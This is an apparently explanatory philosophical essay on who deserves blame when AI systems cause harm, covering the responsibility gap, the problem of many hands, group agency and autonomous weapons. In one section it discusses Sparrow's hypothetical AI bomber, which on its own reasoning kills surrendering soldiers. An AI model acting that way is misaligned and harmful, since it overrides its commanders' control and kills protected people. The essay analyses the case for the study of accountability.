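# Collective responsibility and blame for harms from AI

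## Why might nobody be to blame for a harm done by an AI system?

Collective responsibility is responsibility that belongs to a group, such as a company, an army or a team of engineers, or to people because of their part in one. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can deserve blame, and whether its members are then to blame too. The dispute matters for AI because an AI system can do serious harm when no individual seems to deserve the blame. Nobody may have had enough control over what the system did, or so many people may have contributed that each person's share is small.

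The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, is a standard case in the literature on computers and blame, although it predates modern AI. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave patients massive overdoses in six known incidents. Three of the patients died and the other three suffered irreversible injuries, though nobody meant to hurt them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum goes through the case in a 1994 article, reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics* (2007). The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had fitted earlier models with hardware safety mechanisms, but the Therac-25's designers left safety largely to the software, which contained at least two significant coding errors. A microswitch was also faulty, the error messages were obscure, the testing was inadequate, and the company's safety analysis exaggerated how reliable the system was. In one incident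 the monitors that let technicians watch the patient were out of order, and in another the clinic kept poor treatment records.

### What "responsible" can mean

The question of who was responsible for the Therac-25 deaths combines several questions. One is about what caused them. The programmer whose code failed, the technician who started the treatment and the faulty switch all helped cause an overdose, but nobody would blame the switch.

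To be blameworthy for a harm is to deserve blame for it, and causing the harm is not enough. Nissenbaum uses a two-part test that comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, as Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. The person's action or omission must have contributed to the harm, and the person must have been at fault. Fault includes carelessness. Robert Morris did not intend the widespread damage that his Internet worm did, which was due to a bug in his code, but few people let him off for that reason.

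Liability determines who must pay, answer or be punished for a harm, and it can fall on someone who deserves no blame. Nissenbaum notes that in most countries a milk producer must pay for illness caused by spoiled milk, and a circus tiger's owner for injuries it causes when it escapes, even if they took normal care. Lawyers call this strict liability. Critics find it unjust, while defenders reply that it compensates victims without making them prove fault and gives the people best placed to prevent the harm a strong reason to do so. Vicarious liability is slightly different because it is liability for what somebody else did, as when parents must answer for injuries their reckless child causes.

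A duty to prevent the next accident is different again because it concerns the future. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) proposes that after a disaster investigators should name people to oversee the organisation and correct its defects. Those people may have had nothing to do with the original failure, and they become blameworthy only if they neglect the job.

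A court could therefore have made the Therac-25's manufacturer pay, and a regulator could have demanded new interlocks, without settling whether anyone was to blame. Blame is harder to settle because most accounts of it set two conditions. The control condition rules out blaming people for what they could not have avoided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, blame makes no sense if a person "had no control over the events leading up to the accident". The knowledge condition rules out blaming people who did not know what they were doing. Thompson (2004) combines the two in *The Problem of Many Hands*, where he writes that people are responsible for an outcome insofar as they cause it and do not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He takes this formula to be common to a wide range of moral theories.

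Ignorance is not always an excuse, though. Thompson says an oil company executive can be to blame without having foreseen that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure. Some kinds of failure are so common in organisations that any competent person in charge should expect them and take precautions. The same reasoning ought to apply to a developer who could not have foreseen a particular error by an AI system but knew that errors of that kind were likely.

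### Matthias on machines that learn

In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines take control away from everyone who might otherwise deserve the blame. In his account, the manufacturer of an ordinary machine supplies a manual that sets out how the device will behave in normal use. The operator can then predict the device's behaviour and decide what to do with it, so control and responsibility pass from the maker to the operator. If the device does something outside the manual, the operator had no control over that behaviour, and responsibility returns to the maker. An everyday example is a candle, which needs no written manual. A man who burns down his house with a normally working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

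Some accidents also happen when nobody has control. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible for the loss, and that society deals with such accidents by spreading the cost, for instance through taxes and insurance. He therefore doesn't see blameless losses as new, but he worries about a growing class of machines that routinely cause them.

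He next supposes that the Mars vehicle can learn. After crossing a difficult stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it later uses these records to avoid similar ground. It falls into a hole again, but this time the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was appropriate, that the code was correct, and that the steering depended on records the vehicle collected on Mars, which were not part of the original program.

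Matthias imagines office elevators whose software learns from the flow of passengers. They leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but he cannot predict what the elevators will do on a given afternoon, because the software has been changing its own settings since he installed it. He also could not have removed the mistake beforehand, because the software learns by trial and error, and a maker who wants it to keep learning has to allow errors.

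No manual can list in advance exactly what a machine like this will do. The maker has given up control without the operator gaining it, so Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame either. He calls the result a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm that seems to call for blame, but no human had enough control to deserve it. Learning in use is the clearest source of the gap, but he thinks makers of neural networks generally lose some control even before that. These networks store what they have learned as numerical weights that nobody can read like a program, so their makers can only test them and watch what they do. His argument about learning in use would not apply to an AI model whose weights stay fixed after release, but his argument about unreadable weights still would.

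The argument's weak step is from "could not have predicted this error" to "cannot fairly be blamed for it." Matthias grants in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators in his example without a proper warning, but he sets this aside as a different point. In another footnote, he dismisses statistical knowledge because the fact that 97% of elevators perform within 1% of their best does not rule out a mistake. But a maker can be careless without being certain that a mistake will happen. A maker that knows roughly how often a system goes wrong, and what happens when it does, knows enough to ask whether the system should be used at all. Nissenbaum had already complained that programmers escape blame by treating bugs as a natural hazard of software. Cooper and colleagues find this excuse more plausible for machine learning, where some error is inherent in the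 statistical method, but they still count it among the barriers to working out who was at fault.

Matthias also says at the start that he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. If the elevator's maker lacked control, that may well excuse him from blame, but it may still be right to make him pay. The owner of the escaped tiger pays without being at fault, and a legislature could put the makers of learning machines in the same position. If the argument succeeds, it supports only a gap in blameworthiness.

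### Sparrow's bomber

Three years later the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used similar reasoning to argue against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. He is concerned with future systems that would act on something like their own beliefs and desires and revise them with experience. Sparrow thinks the self-guided missiles of his day raise no moral questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons.

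Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The AI had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the killing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would immediately face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

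He considers the programmers first. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, so those who sent it into battle anyway accepted the risk. More importantly, a system that learns and chooses for itself can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

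Sparrow argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to hold even the commanding officer responsible for its choices. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and answers for the deaths. Sparrow allows that this comparison may be close enough if "autonomous" only means that the weapon is somewhat unpredictable. He denies that it fits a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what such a weapon does but don't determine it.

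The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. On Sparrow's view, holding someone morally responsible means treating them as an appropriate target of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. He argues that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would punish it only if it suffered in a way that other people could take seriously, so that they would have to feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will meet this standard. One that did would be a moral person, whose death in battle ought to trouble us as much as a human soldier's, so there would no longer be any point in sending machines instead of people. Sparrow assumes, but does not prove, that punishment requires suffering. He remarks in a note that it may not if its aim is to reform offenders.

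He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be responsible for what they do. His argument applies only to weapons in this middle region. A drone that bombed the same column because its software failed to recognise a white flag would be much more like the stray artillery shell, and the officer who accepted that risk could again be to blame.

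Sparrow argues that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, and he gives two reasons. First, killing enemies when nobody answers for the decision disrespects them by treating them like vermin, and their grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Second, if nobody can identify those responsible for war crimes, nobody can prosecute them, and Sparrow expects that to have disastrous effects on how armies fight. He accepts that in any war there will be some deaths for which no one can justly be held responsible, but he objects to a kind of weapon that would typically cause such deaths.

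He concludes from this that using such weapons is wrong, because either no one is held responsible, which wrongs the dead, or the military holds the commanding officer responsible, which is unfair to the officer. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the dilemma for a while, but he expects armies to abandon the rule as combat becomes too fast for human decisions and as enemies learn to cut the radio links. However, his two grounds involve slightly different requirements. A prosecution needs a defendant whom it is fair to convict, while the relatives want to know who decided and why, and it is less obvious that only a guilty individual could give them that answer.

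### Many hands

The Therac-25 does not fit either argument. It did not learn or make choices. People wrote its code and decided to leave out the hardware interlocks, and the hospitals could have repaired a monitor or kept better records. Humans had plenty of control over the machine, spread across many people in several organisations.

When many officials contribute in many ways to a government policy, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. The usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the collective. Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility. He defended holding officials personally responsible according to whether they contributed to the outcome and whether they acted freely and knowingly. He then examined the excuses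 officials offer on each point, to see when they remove responsibility and when they only reduce it.

In his later work, Thompson observes that when a leader ceremonially "takes responsibility", the leader usually suffers little and the search for anyone else to blame tends to stop. If only the organisation is to blame, its members are either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. He thinks individuals are easier to find than people suppose if the failure is described narrowly enough. After a huge oil spill, for example, it may be quite possible to name the people who skipped the usual safety precautions on the well, even if nobody can name the person who caused the environmental damage. Yet he concedes that the blame each person fairly deserves may still add up to less than the harm.

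Nissenbaum brought the problem into computing, first in the 1994 article and then at greater length in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She points out that the person who makes a decision and the person whose act most directly causes the harm are often different people, as when a political leader acts on the word of a trusted adviser. Cooper and colleagues set out the four levels at which she finds the problem in the 1996 paper:

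- Companies and other institutions produce software, and no one in them is responsible for every decision.
- Separate groups of engineers write separate parts of a system, often adding code from outside.
- The finished system depends on other software, which may itself be unreliable.
- The software runs on hardware, and it can be hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them failed.

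Most of this happened in the Therac-25 case, where one company produced the bad code and a bad switch, and a clinic kept bad records. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning involves even more people, because different people may choose the data, train the model, test it and monitor it in use, and because many developers start from a model that another company has already trained. They still consider tracing a harm back through these stages a solvable technical problem.

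A good investigation can help with the problem of many hands, since someone had control over each part and records may show who. Even a perfect investigation would not resolve a responsibility gap. If Matthias's elevator had only one programmer and one owner, and every line of code and every passenger's journey were on file, neither of them would deserve the blame on his argument. A single harm can involve both problems if dozens of people build a system that none of them can predict.

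Matthias and Sparrow both consider the candidates for blame one at a time. Matthias's manufacturer would in practice be a company, but he treats it like a lone engineer. Sparrow mentions in a note that others may come to share some responsibility for what an autonomous agent does, for instance by helping it or by setting up the circumstances in which it acts, but does not develop the idea. Neither considers the company or the army as a group agent, an organised group that forms and acts on its own aims and judgements. Suppose that the programmers decided what Sparrow's bomber could do, the commander decided where it flew, and the people who bought it decided whether anyone could call it back. Each can truthfully say that the decisive choice was not theirs, but it is unclear whether the organisation they all worked for could say the same.

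## Can a group deserve blame that its members do not?

People who blame a company or an army for a harm may mean only that its members are to blame or should pay. Joel Feinberg, whose test for blame Nissenbaum applied to the Therac-25, distinguished four such meanings in a 1968 paper (translated into Russian as *Коллективная ответственность*, 2025). Only one of the four is that the group deserves blame its members need not deserve.

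### Four ways to hold a group responsible

A group can be liable without being at fault. Medieval English law put each man in a group of neighbours who vouched for his good behaviour. If he committed a crime and they failed to bring him to trial, every one of them paid a fine. Feinberg thinks this was less barbaric than it sounds, because there was no professional police force, neighbours worked side by side and could watch one another, and everybody knew the rule in advance. He rejects collective criminal punishment today because modern life almost never meets these conditions. The neighbours were vicariously liable but deserved no blame, and Feinberg insists that guilt, unlike liability, cannot pass from one person to another.

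In another kind of case, everyone is at fault but only some people cause harm. A man drinks at a party, drives home at his usual high speed and hits a pedestrian. Plenty of other people drive home from parties in the same way and are lucky enough not to hit anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* quotes Feinberg's view that the driver "is guilty of or for more than we are" but is not necessarily more guilty. Feinberg would not let courts punish the lucky drivers, since nobody can verify how they would have behaved in his place, but he sees no reason why private individuals should think any better of them than of the driver who hit someone. If five AI companies skipped the same safety test and only one company's model hurt anybody, the other four would be in the lucky drivers' position.

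Sometimes every member contributes to the harm. A drowning man cries for help within earshot of a thousand strong swimmers on a beach, and nobody moves. Any of them could have saved him, so each is at fault, and the group's responsibility is the sum of theirs. The contributions can be unequal. In Feinberg's bank robbery, two men carry out a plan that a respected friend has approved, using a gun that someone else lent them. A hired driver helps them escape, and his uncle hides them on his farm. The law convicts all six but puts them in different categories. This kind of responsibility is distributive, meaning it passes to each member.

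In Feinberg's last case, the outlaw Jesse James robs a train carriage full of passengers on his own. If the passengers had rushed him together, they would have disarmed him, with perhaps one or two injuries, but nobody could fairly demand that a particular passenger be a hero. Feinberg concludes that the group was at fault even though no passenger was, because the fault lay in the group's organisation or lack of it. He calls this fault nondistributive, meaning that a group can bear it even if none of its members do.

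The passengers are an odd example, because they had no way of making a decision together, so it is hard to see what group failed to make one. Feinberg also describes a philosophy department that hesitates over a student because nobody wants to supervise his dissertation. It lets him continue when two members volunteer to supervise him. A year later one of them has left and the other has died, nobody else will take the student on, and the department breaks its promise. The remaining members do not feel bound by their colleagues' promise. A sceptic could reply that any of them could have kept the department's word, which would make them more like the swimmers on the beach. Still, the department's obligation passed from one set of members to the next, which could not happen with a carriage full of strangers.

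Hannah Arendt replied to Feinberg in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), agreeing with him that guilt cannot be vicarious. People can be responsible for things they have not done, and may be held liable for them, but they are guilty only of what they did themselves. Arendt thought that the cry "We are all guilty" in post-war Germany, though it sounded noble, mostly helped the people who really were guilty. She also held, as Herzog discusses, that people are responsible for what others did only if they belong to the group in a way they cannot end at will. Citizens usually meet this condition, but an engineer who can resign from an AI company does not, so Arendt's account gives little support for passing the company's responsibility on to its staff.

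### How a company could act for itself

Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can act on its own intentions, and so can itself be at fault. He thought every company has an internal decision structure with two parts. The first is an organisation chart, which sets out who holds which post and who reports to whom. The second is a set of recognition rules, which determine what counts as a decision by the company. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as a requirement that the board vote. Others concern policy, and require the decision to fit the company's established aims.

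He illustrated it with an oil company whose three executives vote on whether to join a uranium cartel. They rely on reports from different departments, which so many people have worked on that any one author's personal motives count for little. If the executives vote to join, by the approved procedure and in line with company policy, their vote is also the company's decision. One of them may have voted yes to please a superior, but that is not the company's reason. If the same executives agreed over a drink to rob a shop, no recognition rule would make their plan an act of the company.

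The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that French distinguished aggregates from conglomerates. An aggregate is a loose collection of people, such as a mob or all the veterans of a war, and blaming an aggregate only means blaming the people in it. A conglomerate has procedures for making decisions and admitting members, so it can remain the same organisation while its members change. French held that a conglomerate's responsibility does not pass to its members. He also pointed to descriptions that can only be true of groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) lists "disbanded" and "passed an amendment" among them. These descriptions show that not every statement about a group can be restated about each member, but they are a weaker argument than the decision procedures, because being able to disband does not make a crowd capable of wrongdoing.

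French first called companies "moral persons", with the same standing in the moral community as human beings. This invited the objection that companies would then also have a person's rights, and he later called them "moral actors" instead. The change barely weakens his case for blame, which depends on what companies can do and not on what anyone owes them.

Courts cannot imprison a company, and the company may treat a fine as a cost of doing business. French therefore proposed that courts order a guilty company to publicise its own wrongdoing. He named the penalty after Hester Prynne, whom the authorities in Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter* force to wear a red letter A. The publicity would damage the company's reputation, which belongs to the company and not to any one employee.

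Larry May accepts that groups act, but he does not think a group is an extra agent beyond its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he sets two conditions for calling an action collective. The members' relations must enable each of them to act in ways they could not alone, and some members must have authority to represent their own actions as the group's. A company's act is therefore a joint act of related people, and it is also vicarious, because an employee who signs a contract does so in the company's place. In the uranium case, May would find three executives deciding together, with authority to act for everyone else.

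May is mainly interested in shared responsibility, which individuals each bear because of their part in a group, including for harms they did not personally cause. He argues that someone whose attitudes help to sustain a climate of racism bears significant responsibility for racist violence, even if he takes no part in it. People also share responsibility for a harm if they could have organised to prevent it and did not. May applies this to "putative groups", which have enough leadership and solidarity to organise themselves but have not yet done so. A dozen engineers who work together every day and all know that nobody is checking a model's safeguards would be a good example, but the train passengers probably would not qualify.

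Virginia Held had gone further in 1970. She imagined three pedestrians who find a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding from the leg. They cannot agree on what to do first, so they do nothing. Held holds them responsible as a group for not finding a way to decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this puzzling, because blaming three strangers just means blaming each of them, and the man needed one sensible person to start helping.

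May would divide blame according to what each member contributed. Michael Zimmerman objects that this would reduce people's blame just because they did wrong together. If ten people push a boulder off a cliff onto a car, adding an eleventh makes each person's push less important but does not seem to make anyone less guilty. Zimmerman holds every willing participant fully responsible. If he is right, the size of an AI team does not by itself reduce anyone's share of the blame, although members who did more or knew more may still deserve more.

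### When a group decides against its members

French's argument works only if a company's intentions are more than a label for what its executives want. Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a more exact reason to think they can be. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) starts by defining an agent as anything that has beliefs and goals and acts on its goals in line with its beliefs. Economists explain firms as agents of this kind, and scholars of international relations explain states the same way. List argues that if these explanations are indispensable, we have good reason to think such agents are real.

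Even a thermostat meets this standard. To be a proper target of blame, an agent must also meet the usual conditions of knowledge and control, and be able to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them. List sees no reason why a well-designed company could not meet all these conditions.

A group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements, as a hypothetical example shows. A committee of three at an AI company decides whether to release a model. Its rule is to release the model only if it was tested well and its safeguards are sufficient.

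| | Tested well? | Safeguards sufficient? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the members vote directly on release, the proposal loses 2–1. Under the premise-based procedure, they vote on each question and apply the rule to the results. Testing and safeguards each pass 2–1, so the group releases the model, although only A would have released it. List illustrates this procedure with a court of three judges and three questions, where the court finds a defendant liable although none of the judges thinks he is.

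The committee has a good reason to work this way. If it followed the majority in every column, it would declare the testing good and the safeguards sufficient but refuse to release the model, which contradicts its own rule. List reports more generally that a democratic group that wants consistent views on connected questions cannot always follow its majority on each of them, and must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject.

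If the safeguards fail and people get hurt, B can say he doubted them, and C can say he would have stopped the release because of the testing. The committee has neither excuse, since its official view was that the safeguards and the testing were both fine.

However, the example shows only that a group can have its own judgement, not that the group deserves blame. Each member cast at least one decisive vote. For example, without B's yes on testing or C's yes on safeguards, the model would have stayed in the lab. If A and C were careless about the safeguards, they are to blame for that. If all three knew that their procedure could release a model that most of them thought unready, they are to blame for using the procedure without a further check.

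The committee alone can be to blame only if every member acted reasonably and something was still wrong with the committee. The most plausible fault is that its procedure triggered no warning when two of its three members thought the release was a mistake. Each member may have reasonably believed that somebody had already checked the procedure. Its designer might be to blame instead, but may have written it for simpler decisions and left years ago.

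Each vote matters less in a larger group. If a board of nine approves a release by 7–2, no single member could have changed the result by switching sides. List suggests a test under which members may still be responsible. It counts a vote if the vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that would have been enough to pass the decision. Five votes are enough on a board of nine, and each of the seven votes in favor belongs to a set of five that would have failed without it.

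List also warns against arguing that a group must be to blame because otherwise nobody would be. Pedestrians in a town centre might converge unforeseeably and cause a stampede without anyone being at fault, and the stampede would be as blameless as a natural disaster. He contrasts this with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company's safety standards were very bad, but no individual was found legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List thinks the company was a candidate for blame in a way that the crowd was not. However, the case does not clearly show group fault without individual fault, because one commentator described the company as sloppy "from top to bottom", which suggests that many of its people were each somewhat careless.

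### Can only people be at fault?

H. D. Lewis's *Collective Responsibility* (1948) calls the idea barbarous. Lewis was especially certain that nobody can be responsible, in the proper ethical sense, for what another person does. If guilt could spread through a group, one person's choice could make another a worse person, which he found preposterous. He discusses a burglary that involves a habitual criminal, a reluctant novice, an acquaintance with a grudge who supplies information, someone who covers the escape and someone who disposes of the stolen goods. In his view, each has committed a different wrong and is guilty in proportion to his part, rather than sharing the blame for one crime.

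This is a good objection to guilt by association, and it counts against May's claim that members should feel responsible for what other members do. It does not count against his point about failing to organise, because the engineers who let the safeguards go unchecked would be responsible for their own omission. It also does not apply to nondistributive blame, which falls on the group and adds no blame to any member.

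Lewis argues separately that society in general is an abstraction and cannot be guilty of anything. He was answering a writer who had blamed society, and even its "structure", when a poor woman steals a loaf for her starving children. In his view, other people may be to blame for leaving her in need, but only as individuals and according to what each could have done. He is probably right about society in general, which has no procedure for deciding whether to feed her. French and List would reply that a company does have procedures for making decisions, and can change them.

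The philosopher David Cooper, in *Collective Responsibility*, gives another reason not to translate group blame into individual blame, as Lewis does. People often blame a group without being able to name anyone in it, although a schoolmaster who says that the Third Form gave him grey hair may just mean Johnny, Mike and Charlie. Cooper argues that even a list of names would not mean the same thing as the name of the group, because a club or a nation continues while its members change. He admits that this is evidence about how people talk, which could be mistaken.

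Manuel Velasquez denies that a company can act. In *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983), he argues that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever formed the intention and carried it out by moving a body under their direct control. A company has no body, so the acts attributed to it always originate in people. List answers that a person's muscles and visual cortex also contribute to everything she does, but we attribute the action to the whole person. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because employees, unlike muscles, are agents, but replies that even if some part of the brain were an agent, the person's actions would still be hers.

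Velasquez also sets aside negligence and omissions when he summarises his argument, and those faults matter most when an AI system does unintended harm. If a company never assigned anyone to test its safeguards, there is no bodily movement to trace to a guilty employee. An individualist would have to find someone whose job was to notice that the test was missing.

Axeman examines French's theory against critics such as John Ladd, who doubted that organisations can be moral at all. Ladd argued in 1970 that a formal organisation is more like a machine for pursuing fixed goals, and that moral considerations enter its decisions only as facts that affect those goals. On this view, a company can take account of the fine for polluting a river, but it cannot refuse to pollute because polluting is wrong. Blaming the company would then make no more sense than blaming a machine.

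If Ladd is right about some companies, those whose procedures leave no room for moral judgement awkwardly escape blame. List answers that an organisation's capacity for moral judgement depends on its design, so the state could require powerful organisations to prove that they have suitable procedures before it lets them operate. On this view, a ferry company that could not be a responsible agent should never have had permission to run ferries. The same rule could apply to companies that build powerful AI. But it would only prevent future cases, and it implies that some existing companies may not yet deserve blame in the full sense.

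Some critics add that companies have no conscious minds. List agrees that companies are almost certainly not conscious, but he thinks consciousness matters for having rights of one's own, not for being responsible. In *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, Marion Smiley grants that groups cannot intend things as individuals do, but argues that this rules out only one notion of moral responsibility, which derives from Kant. She proposes developing another notion that suits groups. That may well be worth doing, but critics such as Lewis could fairly reply that this is not the kind of responsibility they were disputing.

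### Guilty members and innocent ones

Blaming a group may let its guilty members escape blame, as Arendt feared. In principle it need not, because the group's blame does not reduce anyone else's. List says that managers can be responsible for carrying out a decision, directors and owners for authorising it, and founders for how they designed the organisation, so long as they acted knowingly and voluntarily. In practice, a company's public apology may satisfy people and end the search for the individuals responsible. Thompson observed a similar effect when leaders ceremonially take responsibility. Investigators should therefore look at what individuals did even when the company has accepted the blame.

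Punishing a group also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Feinberg admits that whatever harms a group harms its members, even when the fault is the group's alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the US Navy sometimes cancels shore leave for all the enlisted sailors on a ship because several misbehaved, which damages morale and usually doesn't work. If French's publicity orders drive customers away, engineers could lose their jobs, including those who argued against releasing a dangerous model.

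This is a problem about liability, since nobody has to think worse of those engineers. It also arises when courts punish individuals. Lewis points out that a man's punishment can hurt his family badly. He accepts that a teacher who cannot find the culprits may sometimes have to punish the whole class, but he denies that this makes the innocent pupils guilty.

Feinberg's conditions for the medieval neighbours are a reasonable test of when it is fair for members to bear a group's penalty. They should have had strong ties to the group, advance warning of the penalty and some control over the wrongdoers. The directors of an AI company would normally meet these conditions, but a contractor who joined to label data after the harm had happened would not. A fine that the owners pay out of profits is therefore easier to justify than a penalty that the company can pass on by cutting the contractor's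 job.

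## Does blaming a group answer the case against autonomous weapons?

Sparrow considered the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and concluded that none of them could fairly be blamed for his bomber's attack. He did not consider whether the army could be. Several philosophers have since replied that responsibility for an autonomous weapon belongs to a group, or to many people together. They disagree about which people, and about whether being responsible means deserving blame.

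The replies matter mainly for what Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, calls hard cases, in which a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) does harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. But if an engineer programs a weapon to target civilians, or an operator sends it on an unlawful attack, that person has used the weapon as a tool and is to blame.

### Sharing responsibility among individuals

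Marcus Schulzke answered Sparrow in 2013 by pointing to the chain of command. An army divides decisions between ranks and limits what each rank may decide. If an autonomous weapon operates inside this system, Schulzke argued, its creators and its military and civilian superiors can be held responsible for its actions. Each is responsible for their own decisions, such as how to build the weapon or where to allow its use.

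The philosopher Seumas Miller goes further and holds each person responsible for the outcome as well. *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (Miller 2025) describes a strike by a remotely operated drone. A soldier reports a man digging in the ground, apparently to plant a bomb. The drone crew studies video from several angles and confirms the report, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. On Miller's account this is a joint action, because each person intentionally does their part to achieve an end that they all share and none could achieve alone. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. Miller assigns this responsibility only to individuals, so his account does not require the army to be an agent.

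Miller applies the idea to weapons that learn. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and might kill many people, and they used it anyway, they are morally responsible for the unjust deaths that follow. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. In the policy note, Miller writes that "there is not a moral responsibility gap", even if there is a legal one. In a journal article later that year, he qualifies this claim with "arguably" (Miller, 2025).

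The hedge is wise because Miller's definition of a joint action fits the drone strike much better than Sparrow's massacre. The drone crew all wanted the man dead if he was planting a bomb, but nobody in Sparrow's story wanted the surrendering soldiers dead. The people in that story jointly deployed the weapon, and they are to blame for the massacre only if they were reckless or careless in deploying it. Knowing that the weapon might do something terrible is not enough to show that they were. Commanders also know that some human pilots will commit war crimes, but people do not usually blame commanders for every crime by a pilot they trained and supervised properly.

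Miller's argument is therefore strongest against armies that ignore a danger. It is weaker against an army that tested the weapon thoroughly and had good reason to think it would make fewer unlawful attacks than human pilots. He could reply that no amount of testing would justify a weapon that nobody can stop. Miller thinks armies should not use such weapons, though he would allow some "on-the-loop" weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves but which a human can override.

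Miller's example is a warship that uses an automatic anti-aircraft system against a large squadron, with no civilians nearby. There are too many aircraft for a person to choose each target, but the system waits briefly before firing so that the operator can intervene. Miller says the operator is responsible for failing to override it when he should have, perhaps jointly with the analyst and the commander. That seems right if the system plainly malfunctions and the operator does nothing. But if it mistakes one allied aircraft for an enemy among dozens, and the operator has only seconds to notice, he may have no better chance of preventing the death than Sparrow's officer had.

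Miller's most practical suggestion is to give people new duties before anything goes wrong. For example, an army can give a group of commanders a joint duty to check a weapon's targeting after each mission. If they neglect it, they are to blame for an omission that would have been nobody's fault before. This would close some gaps in responsibility, but it cannot help when everyone carries out their new duties properly and the weapon still kills the wrong people.

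### Letting institutions decide who answers

Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, instead argues that a person is responsible when an institution fairly assigns them responsibility, even if no one has first measured their moral contribution to the harm.

He gives three reasons for starting there. First, the individual would otherwise carry an unfair burden. He imagines a commander whose drone is clearing a room ahead of human soldiers. In a split second, the drone classifies someone inside as a combatant, using radar and laser data that the commander could not have interpreted in time, and kills them. Second, armies shape what their soldiers can see and do through the equipment they buy and the doctrine they teach, so it makes little sense to judge the soldier's choice without judging those decisions. Third, some values, such as civilians'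 assurance that soldiers cannot treat them arbitrarily, depend on institutions and not just on well-behaved individuals.

Smith then distinguishes between ways of holding people to account. After an unlawful attack, the company that designed the weapon might have to compensate the victims, the commander might lose a promotion, and others might face criminal charges or public condemnation. To decide who should face what, he borrows the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. Since they might turn out to be a young lieutenant, they would not agree to rules that protect executives and generals and leave the lieutenant to answer for everything, but they would not excuse the lieutenant entirely either, since they might be the executive.

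This would extend accountability well beyond the chain of command, to politicians, contractors and the officials who choose training and doctrine. Smith, who has taught military ethics to officers and midshipmen, gives the example of computer simulations he has seen, which defence consultants use to study tactics and which indirectly influence what the military buys. The simulations contained no civilians. A lieutenant might later be investigated for killing civilians with equipment chosen partly on the basis of those simulations.

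Smith says his account dissolves the responsibility gap, but it does so by changing the meaning of "responsible" from blameworthy to liable. Fair rules can make a company pay or a commander lose a promotion without showing that either deserves blame. Matthias also denied that makers and operators could be held liable, but a lack of control is a weaker reason against making someone pay than against blaming them. Criminal punishment is harder to justify, because people behind the veil would have good reason to reject a rule that could send them to prison for something that was not their fault.

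Niël Conradie's 2023 account stays closer to blame. He argues that an autonomous system will usually work as part of a larger military collective, that the collective can be responsible for what happens, and that its members can then share the resulting burdens. But burdens are easier to share than blame. When a unit loses its funding after an unlawful attack, all its members may be worse off, though as Feinberg insisted, that does not make them guilty.

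### Blaming the army itself

Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, accepts that individuals will sometimes, but not always, be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. He proposes assigning responsibility to the group agents of the military-industrial complex, and to the complex as a whole. He argues that this may close the responsibility gap, or at least lessen its harmful effects, and that autonomous weapons may therefore be permissible in more cases than Sparrow thought.

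Armies and arms manufacturers are good candidates for group agents, because they have the kind of decision procedures French described. The military-industrial complex as a whole is a much weaker candidate, because no board or commander can set policy for all of it and its members compete for contracts. Blaming the complex may just mean blaming the organisations in it.

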